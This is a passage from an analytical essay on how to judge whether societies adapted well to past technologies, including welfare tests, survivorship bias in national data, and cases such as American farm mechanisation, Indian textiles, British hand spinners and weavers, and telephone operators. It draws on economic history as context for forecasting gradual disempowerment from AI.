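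The two tests can give very different results, as in a hypothetical farming district with 20 landowners and 80 tenants. The landowners buy machines, keep 20 tenants to run them and evict the other 60, who find casual work.

| Group | Yearly income each, before | After | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 landowners | $5,000 | $9,000 | +$80,000 |
| 20 tenants who stay | $1,000 | $1,500 | +$10,000 |
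| 60 tenants who lose their land | $1,000 | $400 | −$36,000 |
| All 100 | $1,800 (average) | $2,340 (average) | +$54,000 |

Total income rises by 30%, from $180,000 to $234,000. The winners gain $90,000 and could pay the losers $36,000 to cover every loss, so the change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. If they pay it, the change is also a Pareto improvement. If they don't, the change still passes Kaldor–Hicks, even though 60 of the 100 people have lost 60% of their income.

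The test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its exact reversal can both pass when society ends up with more of one good and less of another. Feldman notes that this problem disappears if there is only one good, or if relative prices stay the same, as the invented district assumes. Major technologies change relative prices enormously, so the test is least reliable for the transitions in a catalogue. Lozada (2021) argues that a change which increases the total stock of goods can pass Kaldor's version even if it makes everyone worse off, because passing depends only on what a better distribution of those goods could have achieved.

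The Pareto test is far too strict for a base rate, because almost every transition would fail it. The Kaldor–Hicks test is too lenient, because nearly any technology that raises total income would pass. The claim that countries are far richer than before they industrialised is close to a Kaldor–Hicks claim, although people often take it to mean that everyone gained.

### When the losers leave the data

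Suppose the 60 tenants move away. Ten years later, the 40 people left in the district have an average income of $5,250, almost three times the old average of $1,800. But the district's average would have risen to $3,000 even if their incomes had not changed, because the people who left were poorer than the people who stayed.

The problem of replacement is that an average can rise because the losers have left, dropped out of the records or, at worst, died. If 300 people in a town of 1,000 are poor, the poverty rate is 30%. If 100 of the poor then starve to death, it falls to about 22%. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that all commonly used poverty measures fall when poor people die, and they propose measures that correct for this.

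For past transitions, the simplest remedy is to keep the original population as the denominator. A historian would list everyone who lived in the district before the machines came, find out what happened to them and their children, and report deaths separately from incomes. In the example, this gives the true average of $2,340 and includes the 60 people who are worse off. Few historical records allow this, and the people who are hardest to trace are often the ones who did worst.

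### American farms, 1910–1970

The mechanisation of American farming is a good test of the four families because the figures are unusually complete. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Farms and Farm Structure*, report that farmers had about 1,000 tractors in 1910, 920,000 in 1930 and more than 4 million from 1953. Tractors also freed about a quarter of the country's cropland, which had grown feed for horses and mules. The output figures below compound the growth rates that Pardey and Alston (2024) give for each decade in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*. The farm share of the population in 1970 comes from the US Department of Agriculture's *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (Effland and Dimitri, 2005).

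| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Farm output (1910 = 100) | 100 in 1910 | about 245 in 1970 |
| Output per unit of labour (1910 = 100) | 100 in 1910 | about 620 in 1970 |
| Number of farms | 6.4 million in 1910 | 2.9 million in 1970 |
| Farm share of population | 35% in 1910 | 5% in 1970 |
| Southern sharecroppers | 776,000 in 1930 | 121,000 in 1959 |
| Nonwhite farm operators in the South | 665,000 in 1945 | under 48,000 in 1974 |

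The census category was "nonwhite", but nonwhite farmers in the South were overwhelmingly Black. An operator was anyone who ran a farm, including tenants and sharecroppers, who gave the landowner part of the crop as rent.

The nation clearly survived, and so did farming as an industry. But an institution's survival counts as success only if the institution was worth having. Sharecropping nearly disappeared, with 84% fewer sharecroppers in 1959 than in 1930. The people themselves survived, and few would regret losing an arrangement that kept so many families poor.

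Average welfare improved a great deal. The American score on Rijpma's composite of national averages rose from 1.09 in 1910 to 2.41 in 1970. Cheaper food must have helped, but so did medicine, electricity and much else, and the composite doesn't show how much each contributed.

Distribution is harder to judge. Rijpma's inequality score for the United States also improved, but none of its four parts compares races or occupations. The number of nonwhite operators in the South fell by 59% between 1945 and 1959, while the number of farms nationwide fell by about a third. The families who left were not necessarily worse off. Olmstead and Rhode argue that many of the lost farms had never been able to support a family, and many people who left found better-paid work in cities, though others did not. The farm census stopped counting people after they left, so farm statistics alone cannot show whether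 this group passed the threshold for distribution.

Control over national decisions became more widely shared, because women won the vote nationwide in 1920 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 finally enforced it for Black Southerners. The tractor was not the main cause of either change. Farmers fell from about a third of the population to a twentieth, so they had fewer votes, although they also organised. Olmstead and Rhode describe farm cooperatives as a way for farmers to keep some control over what they bought and sold. Membership reached 7.7 million in 1956, though this figure counts people more than once if they belonged to several cooperatives.

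The dates only partly show how much of the loss of Black-run farms was due to machines. The number of nonwhite tenants on US farms fell from 718,000 in 1920 to 521,000 in 1940 and 86,000 in 1959. As late as 1945 the country had only 107 mechanical cotton pickers, nearly all of them on irrigated land in the Southwest. At least 31% of the fall between 1920 and 1959 therefore came too early for the cotton picker to explain it. Tractors may account for some of that early decline, but the South was the last region to adopt them widely. Cotton prices also fell, from almost 17 cents a pound in 1929 to under 6 cents in 1931. From 1933 federal programmes paid growers to plant less, which gave landlords a reason to manage with fewer tenants.

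After 1945 the timing is much more consistent with machines displacing workers, since there were about 38,000 mechanical cotton pickers by 1961. But the same pattern would appear if higher wages in the cities drew workers away and landowners bought machines to replace them.

The effect of discrimination is even harder to isolate. Black farmers often had less access to credit and to federal farm programmes, which white farmers usually ran locally. National totals cannot show how many farms they lost as a result. A better study would compare Black and white tenants who grew the same crop in the same county, and so faced the same machines, prices and acreage rules. If the number of Black tenants fell much faster, that would be evidence that something besides machinery contributed. Even then, the study could not fully separate the causes, because a farmer might lose his land when a lender refused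 him a loan for a tractor, and both mechanisation and the refusal would have contributed.

Someone estimating the effect of tractors should try to remove the influence of policy and discrimination from the result, but someone estimating how well societies adapt should leave it in, because a society's laws and prejudices are a large part of how it adapts.

### Control as the outcome

If the worry is gradual disempowerment, the obvious outcome to measure seems to be how much control people keep. People could grow richer and healthier while losing influence, and a forecaster who recorded only welfare would count that as a success until very late. Muehlhauser similarly notes that a global authoritarian regime could do enormous harm without killing a billion people.

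The data for South Africa show how easily this can happen. Between 1950 and 1970, under apartheid, the country's score on Rijpma's composite of average well-being rose from 0.11 to 0.52. Its inequality score also improved, from 0.21 to 0.01. Throughout this period, the law reserved political power for the white minority. Democracy is one of the ten indicators in the well-being composite, but gains in health and schooling easily outweighed its absence.

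But control is partly a means to other things, and people give some of it up willingly. In 1910 more than three-quarters of American farms grew their own corn, and by the early 1980s about a third did. Olmstead and Rhode regard buying food instead of growing it as largely a free choice. A measure that treated all such dependence as a loss would count ordinary trade as a failure to adapt.

The historical data are also poor. By Muehlhauser's figures, less than 1% of the world's people lived in a democracy in 1800. Most transitions before the nineteenth century could not fail on this measure, however badly they went, because people had almost no formal say to lose. Formal rights may also overstate how much say people have, since a country could keep holding elections after they had stopped affecting anything important.

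In every past transition, people who lost influence lost it to other people. Humanity as a whole kept control of its economies and governments each time, but that is of very little use in forecasting whether it will keep control with AI, because no earlier technology could have taken over. Groups that lost influence to other humans while their society's average welfare rose are more informative cases. To find them, a catalogue has to record control and welfare separately for each group, because a combined score would let a gain in income offset the loss of a vote.

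## What does the record show when nations are the unit?

Most of the data that could fill such a catalogue describe nations. Governments count their people, trade and output, and nations usually outlast the people who live in them, so historians can follow some countries for two centuries and compare, for example, France in 1820 with France in 2000. Governments also set tariffs and run schools, so policy advisers want to know how national choices turned out.

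Using nations as the unit hides more than the people who lose out while the average rises. One country's new machines can ruin workers in another country. A study that gives every nation one entry counts Luxembourg as heavily as China. And a conquered state stops producing statistics, so it drops out of the data.

Most national studies also measure adoption, which is different from adaptation. A country has adopted a technology once its people use it, but it has adapted only if they do well on the chosen outcome variable. If a colony's rulers build a railway to carry cotton to the coast, the colony has adopted the railway even if its people gain nothing from it.

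### How long technologies took to arrive

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), the economists Comin and Hobijn estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and computers. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the version published in 2010. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The gap between invention and adoption shrank by about 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented.

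Records seldom show when people in a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the way its use grew. Leaving out the effects of income, their equation is roughly

log of use = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − *T*),

where *t* is the year and *T* is the year of adoption. The last term grows quickly just after adoption and then flattens, with a slope of *c*/(*t* − *T*). In 1960 the slope would be *c*/40 for a country that adopted in 1920 and *c*/10 for one that adopted in 1950. A steeper curve therefore indicates later adoption. Comin and Hobijn estimated *b* and *c* from American data, which they trusted most, and applied them everywhere else. For steam and motor ships, this gave adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

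The method needs long and fairly smooth records. Of the 2,490 possible pairings of 15 technologies with 166 countries, only 1,278 had more than ten years of data, and only 836 of those gave plausible and precise estimates, so the final results cover about a third of the pairs. Some African countries dropped out because decolonisation or civil war had disrupted the expected curve. If such upheaval often accompanies failure to adapt, the remaining sample will look more successful than the full set of countries. The model also fits Japanese shipping very badly, because Japan lost almost its whole merchant fleet in the Second World War. Such a disaster is only a poor statistical fit in a study of adoption, but it could determine whether a country counts as having adapted.

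Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so different technologies are not independent tests of a country.

### Why incomes diverged anyway

Average income in Western countries went from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. If technologies now reach poor countries much sooner, incomes might have been expected to converge. Comin and Mestieri (2018) tried to explain why they didn't in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries.

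They separated the date a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there then use it. On a graph of use over time, a late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down. Their measure of intensity adjusts for income and arrival date, so it does not simply reflect poor countries buying less of everything. The table gives some of the averages, with intensity converted from logarithms.

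| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Intensity in the average country (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47 |
| All 25 technologies | – | 42 years | 47 |

Adoption lags shrank faster outside the West than within it, but the gap in intensity of use grew. Comin and Mestieri estimated that intensity outside the West, relative to the West, falls by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented. A technology invented a century after another would therefore have a relative intensity about 40% lower. The pattern is uneven, since by this measure people in the average country use computers more intensively than cars.

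Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth. They assumed that the best available technology had supported growth of 0.2% a year before 1765 and supported 2% a year afterwards. This change made delay far more expensive. In the long run, the income advantage from being ahead by a given number of years is

income ratio = *e*^(growth rate × years ahead).

Non-Western countries were about 42.5 years behind in 1820. At 0.2% annual growth, that lag makes the leaders' incomes *e*^0.085, or about 1.09, times the followers'. At 2% growth, the ratio is *e*^0.85, or about 2.3. Faster growth could therefore more than double this ratio, which the lag had hardly affected for centuries, even if the lag itself did not grow.

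In the full simulation, the income gap between the West and the rest grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Adoption lags accounted for half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use drove it in the twentieth. If the intensity gap had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

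Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged, and their measure could reflect taxes, bad roads, scarce credit or interest groups that blocked a technology. They also chose technologies with good data from both rich and poor countries, which favours ones that spread widely. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating adoption as success, because nearly all these technologies reached nearly everywhere but the benefits were extremely uneven.

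Non-Western incomes rose almost fivefold between 1820 and 2000, while Western incomes rose more than eighteenfold. Judged against their own past, the non-Western countries were a clear success, but they failed by the standard of keeping up with the West.

Even the fivefold rise is less certain than it looks, because 106 of the 145 non-Western countries in that calculation had no income figure for 1820. Comin and Mestieri filled each gap with the median of the known figures. This is a reasonable way to estimate a group's growth, but if one of these countries was prosperous in 1820 and then declined, using the median as its starting income would hide some or all of that decline.

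The "Western" group also includes Japan, following the economic historian Angus Maddison's classification. According to Comin and Hobijn, Japan's income per head in 1870 was 42% of the average for the countries now in the OECD. Meiji Japan then closed much of the technological gap, while Qing China lost a series of wars and fell in 1912. Grouping Japan with the West makes sense for describing today's rich countries, but it counts a major non-Western success as a Western one.

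A more recent study suggests that the gap in use may be closing for some technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the UN's intellectual property agency, extended the data to 31 technologies. It found an average lag of 41 years, and intensity of use in developing economies at about 53% of the level in advanced ones. For mobile networks, however, intensity was 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G.

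The data behind those three figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, including a farmer near a 4G mast who cannot afford a phone. They are good evidence that the networks arrived, but only weak evidence of how much people use them. For technologies invented before 1990, Fink and colleagues still found that the intensity gap was wider for newer inventions.

### Which great powers pulled ahead

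*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, applies a similar distinction to international power. It argues that a country gains on its rivals more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by inventing it or dominating a new industry. The older view focuses on "leading sectors", such as cotton in the first industrial revolution or chemicals in the second.

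The two views lead to different predictions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, goes through his main cases. Germany had outstanding chemists and a strong chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, so on the leading-sector view Japan should have overtaken the United States. It did not, and computers spread more widely through the American economy.

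Ding attributes the difference largely to how many people a country trains to apply the new technology. Britain had mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures, and the United States later had computer science degrees. His explanation may help answer the question Comin and Mestieri left open, since countries with few engineers would probably use a technology less intensively even after it arrived.

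Among the reviewers, David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, which had a much larger population. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its total output reached 71% of America's and its output per head about 85%. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is of little use for prediction if people can recognise a general-purpose technology only afterwards. Etel Solingen and Xinyue Wei similarly note that Ding does not specify beforehand which training institutions will work.

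The choice of countries matters more for a base rate. Ding says that every country in his historical cases ranked among the top six in a measure of power that combines economic size and efficiency. Because these states were already rich and powerful enough to compete, the case studies cannot show how often a weaker state survived the same technological change. The selection does suit a theory about great powers, and a separate statistical chapter on computerisation covers more countries.

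Rank is also an unusual outcome measure, because only one country can be first. If six powers compete for first place, the success rate is one in six no matter how well their people live. Britain lost its lead to the United States and still became much richer. Counting Ding's losers as failures of adaptation would measure competition between countries more than the effect of technology on people's lives.

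### Indian textiles

A country can also suffer from machines it has not yet adopted. India was a major exporter of cloth in the early eighteenth century. By the middle of the nineteenth, it had lost all of its export market and much of its home market, mostly to Britain, according to Clingingsmith and Williamson's *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (2008). Their earlier paper, *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (2004), puts India's share of world industrial output at about 25% in 1750 and 2% in 1900.

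A falling share can exaggerate the loss, because the rest of the world was industrialising. If world industrial output had grown 12.5-fold over the period, India's share would have fallen from 25% to 2% without any change in its own output. But Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, found a small decline in Indian industrial output during the first three decades of the nineteenth century, as well as a decline in industry's share of the economy.

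By their estimates, however, much of the fall in India's average income came too early for British factories to have caused it. Indian GDP per head dropped from over 60% of the British level in 1600 to less than 15% by 1871. In absolute terms, it fell steadily during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and then stabilised in the nineteenth, when competition from machines was strongest.

Economic historians disagree about how much of the industrial decline was due to each of several causes:

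- **Machines.** British spinners and weavers could sell cloth far more cheaply once they had mechanised. Samuel Crompton invented the spinning mule only in 1779, however, so British machines can hardly explain losses in the 1750s and 1760s.
- **Drought and political disorder.** The Mughal empire was breaking up in the eighteenth century, and droughts became more frequent. Both could make grain scarce. Employers then had to pay weavers more just so that they could eat, which made Indian cloth more expensive abroad.
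- **Trade policy.** Britain banned imports of printed Indian cotton cloth from 1701 and most uses of it from 1722. These laws protected British manufacturers long before they had better machines.
- **Colonial rule.** The East India Company took control of Bengal, a major textile region, after 1757. Under British rule, Indians could not set tariffs to protect their own producers.

Clingingsmith and Williamson weigh local causes, such as drought and political fragmentation, against changes in world prices, and date India's greatest deindustrialisation to about 1750 to 1860. Marginal Revolution University's teaching video *The deindustrialization of India* adds colonisation and trade barriers as possible causes. These causes also worked together. Cheap British yarn did more damage because India's rulers did not want to keep it out, and expensive food made it harder for weavers to compete with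 machines.

Judging roughly by the dates, drought, disorder and the British import laws explain losses before about 1780 better than machines do. Mechanised competition probably did much more of the damage after 1800, when Broadberry and colleagues find that output fell. The effect of colonial rule is harder to judge because it depends on what an independent government would have done. Tariffs might have saved some of the industry, but Meiji Japan later industrialised while treaties with Western powers kept its tariffs low.

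India did not clearly fail on average income in the nineteenth century, since GDP per head stabilised, but it completely lost an export industry. Indians also lost control of their government, though the conquest began too early for British cotton mills to have had much to do with it.

"India" is a questionable unit for 1750, when no single government ruled the subcontinent. Comparing it with Britain sets a huge and varied region against one of the most advanced parts of Europe. *India, the Great Divergence, and the Wreckage of Modernity* (2019), a review essay, discusses Kaveh Yazdani's proposal to compare Europe's most advanced regions with Gujarat and Mysore instead. Both had considerable early industry before they declined. Mysore was also an independent state until the East India Company and its allies defeated it in 1799.

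### The states missing from national data

Mysore has no entry of its own in the adoption data because its territory now belongs to India. Political scientists call a state's loss of independence to another state "state death". A dataset organised by modern countries leaves out most states that lost their independence this way and did not regain it.

Nigeria shows how the choice of unit affects the numbers. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Nigeria adopted steam and motor ships in 1959, a year before independence, although British steamers had already traded along its coast for about a century. The estimate uses the tonnage of merchant ships, so it reflects when Nigeria acquired a fleet more than when steamships first affected people there. Britain conquered the Kingdom of Benin in 1897 and the Sokoto Caliphate in 1903, and combined their lands with many others to form the colony of Nigeria.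 A count of modern nations would therefore include one late adopter, while a count of the states that existed in 1850 would include several that lost their independence, as happened on a larger scale in the conquest of the Americas.

How far the missing states lower a base rate depends on why they disappeared. Suppose a region had 100 states in 1820 and 60 of them survived to 2000. A historian judges that 54 of the survivors had adapted. Of the 40 that disappeared, 15 fell to invaders whose new technology was decisive. The other 25 merged with neighbours or lost wars for other reasons.

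| Cases counted | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving states only | 54 | 60 | 90% |
| All states, with every death a failure | 54 | 100 | 54% |
| Survivors and deaths due to technology | 54 | 75 | 72% |

The numbers are invented, but anyone calculating a base rate for nations has to make this choice. The first row has survivorship bias. In the second, every merger and every unlucky war counts as an effect of technology. The third is usually the best for judging whether states survived technological change, though it requires a historian to decide what would have happened without the technology.

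It can be hard to judge whether a state fell because it failed to adapt to a technology. Mysore's army used iron-cased rockets that impressed the British so much that they developed their own. Mysore fell to a larger coalition after a series of wars, when Britain's industrial revolution had barely begun, so it would be a mistake to call it a failure to adapt to steam or machine spinning. Benin is a stronger candidate, because the British force that captured its capital had machine guns and the defenders had nothing comparable.

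A longer list of states also needs rules for which states to include. Requiring diplomatic recognition from European powers would omit many African and Asian kingdoms, which were often the ones most exposed to European weapons. Counting every self-governing town would make small polities dominate the total. New states are also hard to count, because a country that became independent in 1960 cannot have adapted to the railway as a state in 1860, although its people's ancestors may have had to.

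The fate of a state can also differ from that of its people. Railways and breech-loading rifles helped Prussia win the 1866 war in which it annexed the Kingdom of Hanover. Hanover did not survive as a state, but its people became part of one of the world's leading industrial economies, so they would probably count as a success on average income.

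## What happened to the groups whose work or freedom was at stake?

A state can also survive and prosper while a large group of its people does badly, the opposite of what happened to Hanover. British cotton is the best-known case. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the industry grew from about 1% of Britain's GDP in the early 1780s to 7–8% by 1811–13, as machines took over spinning. Britain would be a success in a count of nations, and the change probably passes the Kaldor–Hicks test too. But over the same few decades, one of the country's largest occupations disappeared and pay in another fell by more than half.

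### Listing the groups first

A forecaster can list every group that stood to be affected, using only what someone could have known when the transition began, and then find out what happened to each. This avoids choosing groups because they lost.

General categories work better than names here. Nobody in 1770 would have thought of enslaved people in Georgia, who grew hardly any cotton at the time, but "whoever grows the raw cotton" was an obvious entry. For the mechanisation of cotton, the list might look like this:

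| Relation to the machines | Who they turned out to be | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Did the same work by hand | British hand spinners | Lost the work |
| Did the next stage of the work | British handloom weavers | Earned much more, then much less |
| Ran the machines | Mill workers | Gained jobs, but real pay hardly rose before about 1850 |
| Owned the machines | Mill owners | Often made large profits |
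| Bought the product | Almost everyone | Paid less for clothes |
| Grew the raw material | Mostly enslaved Americans | Many more people lived and worked in slavery |
| Sold a rival product | Indian spinners and weavers | Lost their export markets |

The share of rows that ended well would be a poor base rate, because it depends on how finely the forecaster divides the groups. Listing the spinners of cotton, wool and flax separately would add two failures without changing what happened. Counting people instead of rows avoids this problem, although some people belong to more than one group. Hand spinners, for example, also bought cheaper cloth, but clothing was a small part of poor families' spending, so the saving could not have made up for a lost income.

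### Hand spinners

Before spinning machines, women all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home, often in the months when farms had no work for them. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, nearly all of them women and children. That was 8% of the population, and probably more than any other occupation outside farming employed.

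In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Crompton's mule reduced this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and power-assisted mules took about 300 hours by 1795. Inventors mechanised wool and flax spinning later, but factories had taken over all three by the 1830s. In 1851, less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

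Historians disagree about how much spinners had earned. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that their wages had risen so far by the 1770s that even crude spinning machines were worth developing. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, found no such high wages in new evidence on hand spinning. If they are right, each spinner had less income to lose. Pay was already falling in some places before the work vanished. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, gives a rate of 4 pence a day in the eastern counties late in the century, down from 7 or 8 pence forty years earlier, though the trade was also moving to other regions.

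Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including surveys of local conditions. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women widely available, including spinning in more than half of the places he had information on. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief received replies from 1,563 parishes, of which 34% had little or irregular work for women and 14% had none.

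The parishes that answered were not a random sample, and a commission on poverty was likely to hear about places with problems. Comparing the places that appear in both surveys is more convincing. Around 1770, only one of them had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40% had spinning. In 1834, half had little or irregular work for women, and none reported any spinning.

Some former spinners took up weaving, but the British cotton industry was too small to employ them all. In 1820 it employed about 366,000 people, including handloom weavers, which was little more than half the 700,000 spinning jobs lost. Many spinners had worked only part of the year, which narrows the gap, but the new jobs were mostly in Lancashire and the spinners lived all over the country. These figures conflict with an older view, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote from the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond,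 that growing trade soon absorbed the spinners and that weaving gave work to anyone who lost a job in spinning.

A list of past transitions can omit even a loss as large as the spinners'. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) points out that discussions of technological unemployment usually feature weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators. The paper suggests that historians neglected spinners partly because these workers were women and children who used simple equipment at home.

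### Handloom weavers

Weavers gained from mechanised spinning at first. Factories produced huge amounts of cheap yarn that people still had to weave, because no machine could do it well enough. Around 1770 a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. In the "golden age" that followed, according to Allen, weavers earned two or three times as much as labourers, and by the early nineteenth century one in ten British men wove cotton.

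Then their pay collapsed. The figures below are the statistician George Wood's estimates, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce. Pay is in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Weaver's weekly pay | Factory worker's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240 | 121 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99 | 124 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 75 (in 1830) | – |
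| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – | – |

A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much of a single food a weaver could buy with a week's earnings. The average across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. Weavers also seem to have worked longer hours as the rate for each piece of cloth fell.

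Much of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came too early to be explained by the power loom, the usual explanation. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when factories employed only 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 working at handlooms. The historian Duncan Bythell, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson rely heavily, dates the wide use of power looms to the 1820s. The early fall more likely happened because weaving was easy to learn and high pay attracted too many people. It was still a result of mechanisation, since spinning machines had created the boom in weaving. After 1820 power looms were probably the main cause, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them.

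Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity also helped bring about the power loom, which ruined them. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. By Allen's calculations, a power loom of that period needed about 36 to 38 passes a minute to earn a normal profit, provided the factory also had a machine for preparing the yarn. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, it would have needed about 64, which power looms did not reach until 1822. Employers had a reason to install such a slow machine only because weavers' wages were high. High pay could also encourage employers to replace workers in other transitions, so an early rise in a group's pay is weak evidence that the group will do well.

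Many weavers stayed in the trade, some because they hated the idea of the factory. At home they chose their own hours and worked alongside their families, and the historian E. P. Thompson described entering a mill as a fall in status from a self-motivated man to a "hand". They also had few other places to work. Power-loom factories preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control, and no other industry near the cotton towns was growing fast enough to employ a quarter of a million people.

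Wage series like Wood's cover only those who were still weaving, so if the younger and more able weavers left for better jobs, the average would exaggerate the losses of the original group. This bias can't explain much of the fall before 1831, since the number of weavers was rising or steady. It matters more for Allen's mid-century comparison, in which building labourers earned three to four times as much as weavers, because by then most weavers had left the trade or died.

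### New tasks and political power

The economist David Ricardo lived through the weavers' collapse. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though no document proves it.

They explain how both of his opinions could be right in different conditions. Pay depends on the extra output from hiring one more person, which economists call labour's marginal product. This can fall while average output per worker rises. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh would add ten more. The owner then installs machines that let four people make 300 pieces. Average output per worker rises from 10 pieces to 75, but a fifth person, with no machine to mind, might add only two. The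 owner has no reason to pay anyone more than that person adds, so wages can fall even though each worker now produces more than seven times as much.

Acemoglu and Johnson say workers can still gain in several ways. An industry that automates may sell so much more that it needs extra people for the tasks machines can't do, or it may create work in a related trade, as spinning did in weaving. In their account, workers gain most when new technology creates new tasks for people. They argue that such tasks became common in Britain only after about 1850, with the growth of railways and heavy industry and of jobs in design, repair and office work.

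The other half of Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is about political power. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together for higher pay. Workers without these rights may get little of the gain even when a technology makes their labour more valuable. Acemoglu and Johnson add that a society can develop machines that replace people or machines that give them new things to do, and that the choice depends on incentives and on who has the power to decide.

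The British record fits this account but doesn't test it well. New tasks, voting rights and unions all spread in roughly the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Allen also explains the power loom as a response to high wages, which gives choice a smaller role, because any competitive industry might have responded the same way.

### Telephone operators

A much better test comes from the United States, where telephone companies replaced operators one city at a time. Operators connected each call by hand until their city's exchange switched to dial telephones, which let callers make local connections themselves. Companies mechanised more than half of the national network between 1920 and 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people in *Answering the Call of Automation*, and 261 of those cities had switched to dial by 1940.

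Similar cities often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, another mid-sized manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until 1939. Large cities tended to switch earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population. They also checked that young women's employment had followed similar trends in early- and late-switching cities beforehand.

To follow individual operators, they matched census records with family trees from a genealogy website, which allowed them to trace women who changed their names when they married. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background who lived nearby, and then compared the results across cities:

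effect = (operators − similar women, in automated cities) − (operators − similar women, in other cities).

In cities without dial telephones, women who worked as telephone operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than similar women to be operators ten years later. In cities that had automated, they were only about 16 points more likely. Automation therefore reduced their chance of still being operators by about 8 points, a third of the original 24-point difference.

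Operators over 25 suffered most. Ten years later, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than they would have been without automation. Operators of all ages who still had jobs tended to be in occupations that paid about 5% less, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. These effects would probably have been larger if many women had not left paid work when they married.

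Women who came of age after the change fared very differently. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50–80%, which removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group that the telephone companies hired. But the share of that group in work did not fall. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses, and the limited wage data show no clear fall in pay.

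Feigenbaum and Gross considered several explanations, and the best supported was that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand, so it depended on other employers wanting to hire these women.

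This is the strongest evidence for adaptation among the cases here, because the study follows the original workers and has a comparison group. But the change it covers was small. Operators made up far less than 1% of the American population, while hand spinners made up 8% of their country's population, so operators would not count as a group under the threshold suggested earlier for judging distribution.

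### The cotton gin and slavery

Spinners, weavers and operators all suffered when demand for their work fell. Enslaved people in the American South suffered when demand for theirs rose.

The cotton gin is on none of the standard lists of general-purpose technologies, and Field uses it as an example of a single-purpose machine. It belongs in the record as an associated invention because it supplied the mechanised mills with cotton. Before Eli Whitney's gin of 1793, one person could clean the seeds from about a pound of cotton a day, according to the Searchable Museum's *King Cotton*. Cheaper cleaning made cotton profitable to grow across much of the inland South. The American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and planters wanted more land and more people to work it.

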